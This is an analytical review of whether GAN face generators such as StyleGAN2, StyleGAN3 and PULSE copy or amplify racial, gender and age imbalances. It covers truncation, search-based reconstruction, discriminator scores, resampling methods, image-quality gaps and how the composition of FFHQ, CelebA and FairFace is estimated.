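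Pries and colleagues also labelled 1,000 images of the average face. The software gave an average probability of 99.75% that the face was white, estimated its age at about 24 and leaned toward labelling it female. Truncation shifted the output toward all three traits. This suggests that truncation favours groups that resemble the average face, which need not be the majority. Women may be an example, since the software labelled only 42% of the untruncated faces as female and truncation raised that share. But other software has found a female majority in FFHQ, so women may not have been a minority. Pries and colleagues propose a more direct test, replacing *w̄* in the formula with a different point and checking whether the output shifts toward the face at that point.

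A group's share of generated faces therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the sampling settings. If 5% of the training faces but only 1% of a StyleGAN2 generator's faces were Black, the network would have lost most of the group if ψ was 1, but might have copied the training mix well if ψ was 0.5. The same caution applies to other traits. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that StyleGAN2's faces scored higher than FFHQ's on two automated measures of attractiveness, by 0.45 and 0.39 standard deviations. Truncation could plausibly cause such a shift.

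### Searching for a face instead of drawing one

Truncated sampling is still random, though over a narrower range. Some programs instead search a generator for a face that meets a condition, and the search can distort the mix even more. The best-known case is *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), which uses a StyleGAN generator trained on FFHQ to turn a tiny, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It starts from a random input and adjusts it in 100 small steps until the generated face, once shrunk, matches the blurred picture. Many faces can shrink to the same few pixels, so the result depends partly on which one the search reaches.

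On 19 June 2020, as The Gradient recounts, a Twitter user shared a demonstration of PULSE. The next day another user posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama that PULSE had turned into a picture of a white man. People then disagreed about where the error came from. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Others objected that data are not the only source of bias, and the researcher Timnit Gebru referred him to a tutorial she had given on the subject. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he got more varied faces, including more non-white ones, from the same StyleGAN and pixelated picture by starting from different random points.

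Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. Widening or narrowing the region of inputs that PULSE searched made no apparent difference, and neither did trying many random starting points, which conflicts with Klingemann's experience. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups. On FairFace photographs, it found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino people. These differences could not explain a strong preference for white faces. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN itself, and cited an earlier count in which 72.6% of its faces were white. But without a count of the training photographs, that figure does not show whether StyleGAN copied the imbalance in its data or added to it.

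Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, showed how a search can add to an imbalance even when the generator copies its data perfectly. Suppose that 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs and 20% are cats, and that a cat's photograph is twice as likely as a dog's to produce a particular blurred picture. Because dogs are so much more common, the probability that the picture shows a dog is still

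0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

so a program that always picks the likelier animal will return a dog. If no blurred picture favours cats more strongly than this, the program will never return a cat, and a 20% minority will vanish from the output. The alternative is *posterior sampling*, which draws an answer at random according to these probabilities. For this picture it would return a dog two-thirds of the time and a cat one-third. Averaged over all pictures, cats then keep their 20%.

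To test this, Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on images that were 20% cats and 80% dogs, then reduced 125 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE reconstructed 101 of the cats as dogs and 10 of the dogs as cats, so cats made up 5% of its output. Posterior sampling with the same generator made 70 errors on cats and 59 on dogs, so cats made up 18% of its output. When cats were 80% of both the training data and the test photographs, PULSE reconstructed 123 of the 125 dogs as cats.

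These results suggest that both sides of the 2020 dispute were partly right. The training data determined which animal PULSE favoured, and the search made the imbalance much worse. The evidence for faces is weaker because Jalal and colleagues' comparison on FFHQ used StyleGAN2 for PULSE and a different kind of generator for posterior sampling. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) found that PULSE tended to produce white faces and changed women's sex more often than men's, but did not separate the effect of the search from that of the generator. PULSE's faces cannot be used to estimate a generator's representation gap because they are not random draws from the generator's output.

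Posterior sampling makes about as many errors on cats as on dogs, and since there are fewer cats, each cat is more likely to be reconstructed as the wrong animal. Jalal and colleagues proved that when one group is a majority and blurring can hide which images belong to it, no method can both preserve the overall mix and give every group the same error rate.

### Where the copy is inexact

In Pries and colleagues' counts, StyleGAN2 without truncation matched FFHQ closely overall. The Black share rose slightly, from 5.09% to 5.52%, but the Indian share fell from 1.83% to 1.00%, a relative loss of 45% and far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. Their conclusion that the two distributions are the same is nearly true for large groups, but not for the Indian group.

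The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the software assigns each face to its most probable category and a slight shift in borderline faces can change the count considerably. The average probability it gave to "Indian" fell only from 4.25% to 3.66%. Even so, the smallest of the six groups had by far the largest relative loss, as one would expect if StyleGAN2 copied large groups well and lost part of small ones.

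Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, compared three sets of generated faces with their training photographs. One set came from a StyleGAN2-ADA generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. The ethnic mix hardly changed between the photographs and the generated faces, with the Black share going from 11.49% to 12.20% and the white share from 80.45% to 80.20%. This gives the copying view only limited support, because the generator took a person's identity as an input and its operators requested 60 images for each of 10,572 identities, which fixed much of the mix in advance.

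The male share of the same set nevertheless rose from 55% to either 61% or 67% (the published male and female figures add up to 106%, so at least one is wrong). Huber and colleagues infer that the generator turned some women into men. But the women in CASIA-WebFace may have more photographs each than the men, and giving everyone 60 images would then raise the male share even if the generator changed no one's gender.

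The other two sets came from DiscoFaceGAN, a GAN trained on FFHQ that lets users control identity, pose, expression and lighting. Black people made up 10.44% and 9.93% of these sets, close to their 10.70% share of FFHQ. But the share of people aged 60 or over fell from 4.03% in FFHQ to 0.57% and 0.19%. The age software was right only about 60% of the time, but if it erred equally on real and generated faces, its errors could not explain such a large drop. In the StyleGAN2-ADA set, by contrast, the share of older people rose from 2.96% to 3.36%. DiscoFaceGAN or the way its users sampled it must therefore have removed most of the older faces. This suggests that a generator can closely match its training data on race and still under-represent an age group.

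### Why the copying and amplification results differ

The experiments that support amplification and those that support copying differ in almost every respect except the size of the minority, which was about a fifth in both:

| | Jain and colleagues, 2020 | Maluleke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | DCGAN and ProGAN | StyleGAN2-ADA |
| Image size | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Training photographs | 17,245 of engineering faculty | 12,000 from FairFace for each generator |
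| Length of training | 50 passes, under 1 million images | About 2,000 passes, 25 million images |
| Minority | 20% feminine, 24% non-white | 20% Black or 20% white |
| Faces that workers could not classify | Rare, and counted in the total | Common, and left out |

Architecture is a strong candidate for causing skew. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compares GANs on a standard test in which each training image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. DCGAN produced only 99 of them, StyleGAN2 produced 940, and the paper's own design, R3GAN, produced all 1,000. A network that drops nine-tenths of its categories could easily distort the shares of larger groups as well.

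The test result is also a reason not to assume that StyleGAN2 reproduces small categories in their original proportions. Besides counting combinations, the test measures how far their proportions are from equal, with 0 meaning exactly equal. A generator that missed 60 combinations and made the other 940 equally often would score below 0.1. StyleGAN2 scored 0.42, so it must have made some combinations much more often than others. Each combination was only 0.1% of the data, far less than any group in Maluleke and colleagues' study, but the result is consistent with the apparent loss of Indian faces in Pries and colleagues' counts.

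The training method matters as well as the network's design. In a standard GAN, the discriminator scores each image separately, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between fake and real. R3GAN's training instead compares each generated image's score with a real image's score. This maintains a boundary near every kind of real image, which discourages the generator from leaving any out. When Huang and colleagues trained one small network both ways, it produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations with the standard method and all 1,000 with R3GAN's.

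Training length probably explains less. Bachoc and colleagues' theory implies that minorities take longer to learn, and Maluleke and colleagues trained for far longer than Jain and colleagues did in 2020. But DCGAN still appeared to lose most of the feminine faces in the 2018 experiment on engineers' faces, which used about 12.6 million training images, including repeats (925 passes over 13,634 photographs). That is half as many as Maluleke and colleagues used.

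The effects of resolution and labelling are hard to separate, because small, blurry faces are difficult to classify and the two research groups handled them differently. Jain and colleagues' workers may have defaulted to "masculine" and "white", whereas Maluleke and colleagues dropped every face that workers could not classify. Dropping these faces avoids bias toward the default label, but it would hide a real loss of minority faces if the generator had made many of them unrecognisable.

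The datasets differ too. "Non-white" in the faculty photographs covers several groups, each rarer than the 24% total, whereas Maluleke and colleagues' minority was a single group that workers could identify fairly reliably. Researchers could test which of these differences matters most by training DCGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA on the same photographs, at the same resolution and for the same number of images, and having the same workers label both outputs. For now, architecture and labelling seem the most likely explanations, and if either is right, the losses measured for DCGAN are probably a poor guide to later GANs.

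Newer designs may copy their training data more closely. Recall estimates the fraction of training images that resemble something the generator can make, and on FFHQ it is 0.49 for R3GAN and 0.43 for StyleGAN2. But recall, like the birthday test, does not show which groups the missing images belong to. A brief search of preprints found no counts by demographic group for R3GAN or any other face GAN introduced in 2025 or 2026, so whether their wider coverage also brings smaller representation gaps is an open question.

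## The view that the network learns to prefer some faces

On this view, a GAN develops its own preference for some kinds of face during training. The discriminator comes to score them as more realistic, and the generator, which learns only from those scores, produces more of them. Balancing the training photographs might then fail to remove the skew. The main evidence is a study by Grissom and colleagues, in which one trained discriminator gave darker faces lower scores. But the study scored real photographs and did not count generated faces. Also, in an ideal GAN, a low score for a group would mean that the generator produces that group's faces too often, not too rarely.

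### How StyleGAN3's discriminator scores faces

In their first study, Grissom and colleagues used NVIDIA's released StyleGAN3 discriminator to score every photograph in FFHQ, the dataset NVIDIA had trained it on. They then had 300 raters label the perceived race of faces from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring photographs. White faces made up 74% of the top 100, which included no Black faces. In the bottom 100, Black faces were the largest group.

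The bottom 100 are stronger evidence than the top 100, because a random draw of 100 FFHQ photographs would contain about four Black faces, far too few to be the largest group. The top 100 were 74% white, which is close to what a random draw would give if the crowd workers who labelled an FFHQ sample for Maluleke and colleagues were right to label 69% of it white. The software Pries and colleagues used put the white share lower, at about 58%. If 4% of FFHQ faces are Black, a random 100 would include no Black faces about 2% of the time.

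Grissom and colleagues also compared each score with the photograph's relative luminance, a measure of brightness calculated from its red, green and blue values:

*Y* = 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*

The discriminator's scores rose roughly linearly with luminance and were higher for lighter skin, even though very bright photographs are uncommon in FFHQ. Many of the top-scoring images showed pink hair, which is rare, and some unusually red images scored even higher. Grissom and colleagues conclude that the discriminator does not merely reflect the colours of its training data, and they call its behaviour pathological.

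For their second study, they searched Google Images for new photographs of Asian, Black and white men and women with long or short hair. They cropped the results to the face and recruited workers on the survey platform Prolific to label them. After they dropped images on which fewer than two-thirds of the workers agreed about race, 1,043 images remained, with at least 50 for each combination of race, sex and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest and Black men with long hair lowest. Long hair lowered men's scores in all three groups, with the smallest drop for Asian men. Hair length made little difference to women's scores, except that Black women with long hair scored lower than Black women with short hair.

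Two regressions had similar results. In the first, which used only an image's average colours, red raised the score strongly, blue raised it less and green lowered it. Green makes up over 70% of luminance, so brightness alone does not explain the scores. The second used workers' ratings of each face on seven-point scales. Long hair and dark skin lowered the score most, while femininity and features that workers rated as typically European raised it. Many of these traits occur together, and Grissom and colleagues treat the regressions as supporting evidence, not as a way to isolate any one trait's effect.

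The second study is also harder to interpret than the first because its images differed from the discriminator's training images. The FFHQ training photographs include hair and background, whereas the study's images showed little beyond the face. The searches for Black men also used the word "locs", so hairstyle varied with race as well as hair length.

Grissom and colleagues infer from these results that the output is skewed: "if the discriminator is biased, the generator will be, as well." One of their own observations fits this poorly. Earlier research they cite found that StyleGAN generates white women most often, so they expected short hair to lower scores. Instead, it raised them, and short-haired white men scored highest. If high scores simply made a kind of face more common, StyleGAN should have generated short-haired white men most often.

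### What a low score would mean in an ideal GAN

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the ideal discriminator follows from the training objective in a few lines. Take one image *x*, with density *p*<sub>data</sub> among the training photographs and *p*<sub>g</sub> among the generated images. If the discriminator gives it the score *D*, the image contributes

*p*<sub>data</sub> log *D* + *p*<sub>g</sub> log(1 − *D*)

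to the quantity that the discriminator tries to maximise. Raising *D* increases the first term and reduces the second. The best score is the one at which these effects cancel:

*p*<sub>data</sub> / *D* = *p*<sub>g</sub> / (1 − *D*), which gives *D* = *p*<sub>data</sub> / (*p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>g</sub>)

The score therefore depends on how common an image is in the data *relative to the output*. A kind of face that makes up half of both scores 0.5, and so does one that makes up a thousandth of both. For a group with a training share of 4%, and generated faces that match the real ones in every other way, the ideal scores are:

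| Group's generated share | Score for the group | Score for all other faces |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6% | 0.40 | 0.51 |

If StyleGAN3's discriminator were ideal, its low scores for Black faces would mean that the generator made too many of them. The formula also weakens the argument from pink hair, because an ideal discriminator gives high scores to whatever the generator makes too rarely, whether or not it is common. If StyleGAN3 rarely produced pink hair, real photographs of pink hair should score well, even if FFHQ contains few of them.

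Grissom and colleagues' inference is reasonable for a single step of training. If the discriminator stayed fixed and scored lighter faces higher, the generator could raise its score by making its faces lighter. But the discriminator keeps learning too. Once light faces became more common in the output than in the training data, an ideal discriminator would lower their scores, which would push the generator back toward darker faces. A lasting shortage of dark faces therefore requires a discriminator that fails to respond to the shortage.

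### Why real scores do not settle the direction

Real discriminators may well fail in this way, so the low scores do not show that StyleGAN3 *over*-produces Black faces either. The formula also describes individual images, not groups. Suppose that generated Black faces had a telltale flaw, such as blurred hair. An ideal discriminator would give high scores to real photographs of Black people and low scores to the generated faces, whatever the group's share of the output. Real discriminators have limited capacity and may rely on cruder cues. If the generator's worst images tended to be dark, the discriminator could learn to give dark images low scores, including real photographs of Black people. Scoring generated faces as well as real ones would help separate these cases.

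*Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (2024) describes a cue of this kind in a face generator that lets users change the lighting. Its training uses software that estimates the lighting in each photograph, and the estimates for dark-skinned people form a separate cluster. According to the paper, the discriminator can easily learn this link between lighting estimate and skin tone, and it then forces the generator to reproduce it. This affects how dark-skinned faces look under different lighting, but it may not affect how often they appear.

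Scores also change during training. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, trained a GAN on small pictures of animals and vehicles and recorded the scores of individual training images every 100 steps between steps 30,000 and 40,000. The scores fluctuated widely, and so did the ranking of 50 images by score. Grissom and colleagues scored FFHQ with a discriminator from a single point in training. An average over thousands of photographs should be steadier than one photograph's score, unless the discriminator's scores for dark images all rise and fall together.

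Lee and colleagues wanted to use the scores to find under-represented images, so they looked for a more stable measure. They began by rearranging the ideal formula:

log(*D* / (1 − *D*)) = log(*p*<sub>data</sub> / *p*<sub>g</sub>)

A value above 0 means that the generator produces that kind of image too rarely. For a group with 4% of the data and 2% of the output, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. (Some GANs instead use the hinge loss, for which the ideal score is 1 for everything under-produced and −1 for everything over-produced, so the score doesn't measure the size of the gap.) The researchers averaged this value over many steps and measured how much it varied. They expect scores for rare kinds of image to vary more, because few examples constrain the part of the discriminator that responds to those images' features.

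The method worked in simple tests. With data in the form of 25 clusters of points, the clusters with high average values were the ones missing from the output. With 90% red and 10% green digits, the variance was 0.186 for green digits and 0.077 for red. Lee and colleagues then combined the average and the variability into one discrepancy score and applied it to CelebA, where a higher score should indicate a worse-represented image:

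| Attribute | Share of data | Share of output | Relative loss | Score with attribute | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache | 4.16% | 0.16% | 96% | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Pale skin | 4.30% | 0.35% | 92% | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Double chin | 4.67% | 0.44% | 91% | 2.53 | 2.22 |
| Bald | 2.24% | 0.68% | 70% | 2.94 | 2.22 |
| Hat | 4.85% | 2.31% | 52% | 3.65 | 2.16 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.51% | 3.30% | 49% | 2.78 | 2.20 |
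| Grey hair | 4.20% | 2.27% | 46% | 2.45 | 2.23 |

Images with six of the seven attributes had clearly higher scores, as the method predicts. But the scores do not reliably indicate the size of the loss. Hats had by far the highest score and lost about half their share. Pale skin apparently lost 92% of its share, with almost no difference in score.

Some of these losses may not be real. Lee and colleagues counted attributes in the output using classifiers with over 95% accuracy, but a classifier that never detected pale skin would be 95.7% accurate on CelebA. If the classifier missed most pale faces, the generator may have lost few of them, and the unremarkable score would be correct. Either way, a method that detects under-representation from discriminator scores still needs a separate count to confirm its findings, and Grissom and colleagues' scores need one even more because they come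 from a single point in training.

### Evidence from counts of the output

Lee and colleagues did count generated faces by race. They trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels and labelled both the photographs and the output with the same kind of software. All three of the groups they examined lost share, whereas Pries and colleagues, who used a generator at StyleGAN2's published standard, had found a clear loss only for Indian faces:

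| Perceived race | Lee and colleagues: FFHQ → StyleGAN2 | Pries and colleagues: FFHQ → StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.80% → 3.00% | 5.09% → 5.52% |
| Middle Eastern | 4.04% → 3.18% | 5.13% → 5.01% |
| Indian | 2.08% → 0.81% | 1.83% → 1.00% |

Lee and colleagues' figures are averages of two training runs, and the Black share varied by only 0.13 points, so the fall is unlikely to come from one unusual run. Shorter training is a more plausible reason for the disagreement. Their generator processed about 4 million images (250,000 steps of 16), less than a sixth as many as each of Maluleke and colleagues' generators. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ overall from real ones, was 14.07. NVIDIA's StyleGAN2, sampled without truncation, scores 2.74 on FFHQ, though at a higher resolution. If training length is the reason, small groups lose share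 early and regain it later, as Bachoc and colleagues' theory would suggest. Truncation could also cause such a loss, if Lee and colleagues used it.

It is unclear whether these losses reflect a preference for lighter faces or a tendency to shrink small groups, because all three groups are small and the smallest lost the most. But Black faces lost a larger fraction of their share than Middle Eastern faces (38% against 21%), despite being slightly more common in FFHQ. We would expect this if the network preferred lighter skin, but the difference is based on two training runs and on labels that are unreliable for Middle Eastern faces.

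An evenly split training set gives a cleaner test, since neither group is rare. Maluleke and colleagues' StyleGAN2-ADA generator kept an even mix of Black and white faces to within sampling error, and so did Perera and Patel's. StyleGAN3 uses the same discriminator design as StyleGAN2, so if that design tended to reduce the share of Black faces, these generators should have produced fewer Black faces than white ones. However, the discriminators trained on FairFace may not have learned the same colour preferences as those trained on FFHQ, and nobody checked by scoring faces with the FairFace discriminators.

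Experiments on simpler images show that a GAN can favour one half of an even split. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, trained a GAN ten times on handwritten digits, half of them with inverted colours. Some of the trained networks produced mostly white images, others mostly black, and few produced an even mix. The favoured group thus depended on the training run. A bias like this could make any single face generator skew towards white faces, but it would not make generators in general do so. (They also trained ProGAN on CelebA and noticed few dark-skinned faces in its output, but they judged this by eye and had no training share to compare it with.)

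*RepFair-GAN*, a later study by Kenfack and colleagues, found a 60 to 40 skew on house numbers and traced it to the discriminator's training. They measured the gradients from each group's images, which determine how strongly those images change the discriminator. The two groups' gradients were about equal at first but then diverged, and the generator came to favour the group with the larger gradients. To test whether this link was causal, they capped the gradients. On the digits, caps between 2 and 10 produced an even mix. Caps of 20 or more were too loose to prevent the skew, and caps of 1 or less stopped the network from learning to draw digits.

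This is the best evidence that a discriminator can cause a skew without any imbalance in the data. It supports the general idea behind Grissom and colleagues' inference, but not their use of scores as the measure. How strongly a group's images changed the discriminator during training predicted which group was favoured, and that effect cannot be measured from a finished discriminator's scores.

### How often, whether at all, and how well

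A claim that a GAN "prefers" white faces could refer to any of four properties: how often the generator produces faces from a group, whether it can produce them at all, how good those images look, and how the discriminator scores them. A skew in one doesn't imply a skew in the others. Truncation, for example, removes faces from the output that the network can still produce. A generator could also match a group's share of the training data but produce poor images of that group.

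Resampling a trained generator is one way to study what it can produce. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, start from the fact that a generator stretches some regions of its input space and compresses others. Where it compresses, many inputs lead to nearly the same image, so that image appears often. Where it stretches, the same number of inputs covers a wide range of images, and each of them is rare. The amount of stretching at an input *z* is

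σ = √det(*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*)

where *J* is the matrix that records how fast each output value changes as each input value changes. MaGNET draws a large number of inputs evenly, about 250,000 for StyleGAN2, calculates σ for each, and then picks among them with probability proportional to σ. This cancels the stretching, and the samples spread evenly over everything that the generator can make.

Humayun and colleagues applied the method to StyleGAN2's mapping network, and the split between female and male faces moved from 67–33 to 60–40 without retraining. They describe this as a 41% reduction in gender bias because the distance from an even split fell from 17 points to 10. The change shows how much a group's share can depend on the way users draw the inputs. They compared the output with equal shares and not with FFHQ, so the result does not show whether ordinary sampling had a representation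 gap.

Sampling evenly across the images a generator can produce does not give groups equal shares. A group's share depends on how much of the generator's range it occupies, so a group that appears with more varied hair, hats and backgrounds may get a larger share. Resampling also cannot recover what the generator never learned. In one test, Humayun and colleagues trained a different kind of generative network on pictures of the digit 8, most of them coloured cyan. Resampling made the colours much more even, but reds, which had been scarce in training, remained scarce.

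If a group missing from ordinary samples appears under MaGNET, the generator can produce it but ordinary sampling rarely does. If the group is still missing, the generator may never have learned it, or the group may occupy too little of the generator's range to show up. MaGNET also produces more of the malformed images that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. With a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces, it produced more images of young people, bald people and hats, but also more that did not look like celebrity faces. As *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) notes, MaGNET assumes that the network learned a good enough approximation of the real range of images, and researchers do not yet know how to test that.

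A later paper, Humayun's *Polarity Sampling*, adds a sampling parameter, ρ. At ρ = 0 the output resembles the training data, while strongly negative values favour typical images and strongly positive values favour rare ones. The method achieves a better trade-off between quality and variety than truncation does. Negative values could still reduce minority groups' share of the output because, like truncation, they favour typical images.

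Changing the training may also widen a generator's range without changing how often it generates faces from a group. Lee and colleagues continued training their StyleGAN2 with extra weight on the photographs that their discrepancy score flagged. The fraction of Black FFHQ faces that resembled something the generator could make rose from 0.27 to 0.30, but the Black share of its output stayed at 3.0%. The increase in the fraction is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be chance. For Indian faces, both measures rose, with the share of output going from 0.81% to 1.16%.

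### Whether some groups' faces look worse

Maluleke and colleagues measured image quality by showing crowd workers pairs of faces and asking which was more likely to be fake. They collected 54,000 comparisons among 3,000 generated faces, 1,000 from each of their FairFace generators. They then ranked all the faces with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a strength *s* and sets the probability that image *i* beats image *j* to *s*<sub>i</sub> / (*s*<sub>i</sub> + *s*<sub>j</sub>).

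White faces made up 48.4% of the top quarter of the ranking and 15.2% of the bottom quarter, while Black faces made up 26.3% and 32.1%. The difference could come from the generators, but it could equally come from the workers or the original photographs. Maluleke and colleagues therefore ran a control with 1,700 pairs of *real* FairFace photographs. Workers preferred the white face 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so some of the preference does not come from GANs. Cameras may have captured darker skin less well, or workers may have favoured faces of their own race, but Maluleke and colleagues did not know the workers' demographics.

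The control also provides a baseline. The supplement to the paper gives raw counts for pairs in which one generator had made both a white and a Black face:

| Source of both faces | Pairs | White face preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on 20% Black faces | 1,173 | 60.4% |
| Generator trained on 50% Black faces | 2,193 | 59.5% |
| Generator trained on 80% Black faces | 1,458 | 54.7% |
| Real photographs | 1,700 | 55.2% |

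Workers' preference for white faces was about as strong as it was with real photographs when 80% of the training faces were Black, and four or five points stronger when 20% or 50% were. This suggests that the 20% and 50% generators added to a quality gap already present in the photographs or in the workers' judgements. The excess is a little larger than chance would usually produce if every comparison were independent, but workers saw the same faces repeatedly, so the real uncertainty is greater. If the excess is real, the generator trained on an even mix kept Black faces at their full share but made them look somewhat worse.

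Representation in the training data also appears to affect which generator produces the best images. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the generator trained on 80% white faces and none from the one trained on 20%. Of the 25 highest-ranked Black faces, 19 came from the generator trained on 80% Black faces and two from the one trained on 20%. A generator that makes more faces from a group has more chances to place one near the top, so Maluleke and colleagues divided each count by the group's training share. After this adjustment, the generator trained mostly on each race still led in that race's top 25, but its advantage almost disappeared in the top 500. Overall FID would not have revealed these differences, because the three generators scored nearly the same, between 5.60 and 5.68.

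*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* applies a stricter version of the same control to attractiveness, a different trait from realism. It compares generated faces with photographs within each racial group, then compares those differences across groups. On three automated measures, the gain in attractiveness from photographs to generated faces was 0.45 to 0.73 standardised units larger for white faces than for Black faces. A constant bias toward white faces in the measures would not explain this result, because the within-group subtraction removes it.

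Poor image quality also affects how often a group is counted. In Maluleke and colleagues' ranking, workers could not determine the race of 2.8% of faces in the top quarter and 41.1% of those in the bottom quarter. Their count of Black and white faces excludes these images, so it may undercount any group that a generator renders poorly.

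## Which mix the generator was trained on

The training share is often less reliable than the generated share. Researchers can generate and label as many faces as their budget allows, but they often use a published figure for the training share, which may come from a small sample, a different labeller or another version of the dataset.

### What FFHQ, CelebA and FairFace contain

NVIDIA built Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) from Flickr photographs whose owners allowed reuse, according to the dataset's official page. Software aligned and cropped the faces and filtered out some images, and crowd workers then removed statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. NVIDIA warns that FFHQ inherits "all the biases" of Flickr. The company lists details such as the photographer, licence and upload date for each photograph, but not the person's race, sex or age. FFHQ therefore has no official racial breakdown,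 and every published figure is an estimate.

The estimate of 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither comes from 1,000 photographs that Maluleke and colleagues had crowd workers label. Researchers who used software found Black shares of 4.80% (Lee and colleagues), 5.09% (Pries and colleagues) and 10.70% (Huber and colleagues). In a sample of 1,000, chance could easily explain the gap between 4% and 5%, but not the gap between 4% and 10.70%, so the crowd workers and Huber and colleagues' software must have used different criteria for who counts as Black.

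Estimates of the white share vary even more. Pries and colleagues' software gives 57.75% if each face counts toward its most probable group, but 48.89% if one averages the probabilities. The crowd workers' figure of 69% may be higher partly because they could choose only white, Black, neither or "cannot determine". The software had separate categories for Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which received 15.7% of its labels, and the workers may have called many of those faces white.

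In the Cybernetic Forests blog post *This Black Woman Does Not Exist*, an artist describes generating hundreds of women's faces with StyleGAN before he got one convincing picture of a Black woman. He then informally counted 102 Black women (2.55%) in 4,000 FFHQ photographs and 1,152 white women (28.8%) in another 4,000. These are one person's judgements, and he cautions that, as a white man, he has no authority to determine anyone's race. But he looked at far more photographs than the crowd workers did, and his count fits a total Black share of about 5% if Black men and women are about equally common in FFHQ. White women outnumbered Black women 11 to 1 in his counts, so the training data probably explain at least part of his difficulty in generating Black women's faces.

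CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities from the internet. A professional company labelled them for attributes such as smiling and pale skin, but not for race. 58.32% of the photographs are labelled female. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) point out in *FairFace* that politicians may be older than most people, actors may be more attractive, and professional photographers take most pictures of public figures. They labelled 3,000 random faces from each of several datasets that lacked race labels, and found that most face datasets, especially those of celebrities and politicians, were skewed toward white people.

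Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to reduce this skew. They first labelled 7,125 random faces from YFCC-100M, a large public collection of Flickr photographs, to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country, and stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. The dataset has seven racial groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The researchers dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. The balance is only approximate, and white faces outnumbered Black ones by 57 to 43 in the FairFace images that Perera and Patel used.

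Three crowd workers labelled each FairFace image, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the image, and the researchers discarded it if those three also disagreed. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and checked by hand the images where it disagreed with the workers. This procedure favours faces that viewers find easy to classify. Nobody removes ambiguous faces from a generator's output, so the output may contain more of them than the training data even if the generator reproduces each group's share. That could be one reason workers placed about a third of the faces from Maluleke and colleagues' FairFace generators in neither of the two groups used for training.

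### How the training images can differ from the published dataset

Researchers rarely train a network on a dataset without changing it first. The 2018 study of engineers' faces by Jain and colleagues began with 19,843 images, 4,211 from university staff pages and 15,632 from Google Scholar profiles. The researchers discarded 6,209 of these, nearly a third, after a face detector found no face in them. This was mostly harmless, because almost all the discarded images were Google Scholar pictures without a human face, usually the site's default avatar.

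Even so, the number of images originally collected from each source is a poor guide to the final mix. Google Scholar supplied 79% of the original images, but only 69% of the training set if all the discarded images came from there. An estimate of the share of women that combines separate figures for the two sources would have to weight the Google Scholar figure by its share of the training set.

A detector that misses real faces can do more damage. Suppose that a group makes up a fraction *t* of a published dataset, and that the detector keeps a fraction *k* of the group's photographs and a fraction *m* of everyone else's. The group's share of the training set is then

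*tk* / (*tk* + (1 − *t*)*m*)

If a group makes up 20% of the published dataset and the detector keeps 85% of that group's photographs but 95% of the others, the group's share of the training set is 18.3%. A generator that reproduced this share exactly would appear to under-represent the group by 1.7 percentage points if researchers compared its output with the published 20%. Filters on this scale are common. In *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a study of face perception, preprocessing cut CelebA from 202,599 images to 163,456, a loss of about a fifth.

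Subsets of FFHQ also differ from one another. Two studies of software that makes faces look older or younger both started from its 70,000 photographs:

| Study | Reason for removing photographs | Male training images | Female training images | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangled Lifespan Face Synthesis* (2021) | Unreliable age labels | 14,232 | 14,066 | 50.3% |
| *Continuous Face Aging via Self-estimated Residual Age Embedding* (2021) | Uncertain sex or age, conflicting age labels, dark glasses, extreme poses | 12,488 | 13,563 | 47.9% |

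Both studies dropped more than half of the photographs, and the male shares of the remaining photographs differ by more than two percentage points. Filtering out photographs of people whose sex or age is uncertain could easily remove a larger share of some groups than others. For example, software may have difficulty determining the sex of small children.

Other researchers change the mix on purpose. *High Resolution Face Age Editing* (2020) describes a version of FFHQ with nearly equal numbers of people at each age from 20 to 69. The researchers kept at most 1,000 photographs for each year of age and, where there were fewer, added faces from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, for a total of 47,990 images. Older people are much more common in this set than in the original, so a generator that matched its age mix would seem to over-represent them if compared with FFHQ. The added faces may also include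 too few people from any group that StyleGAN under-represents.

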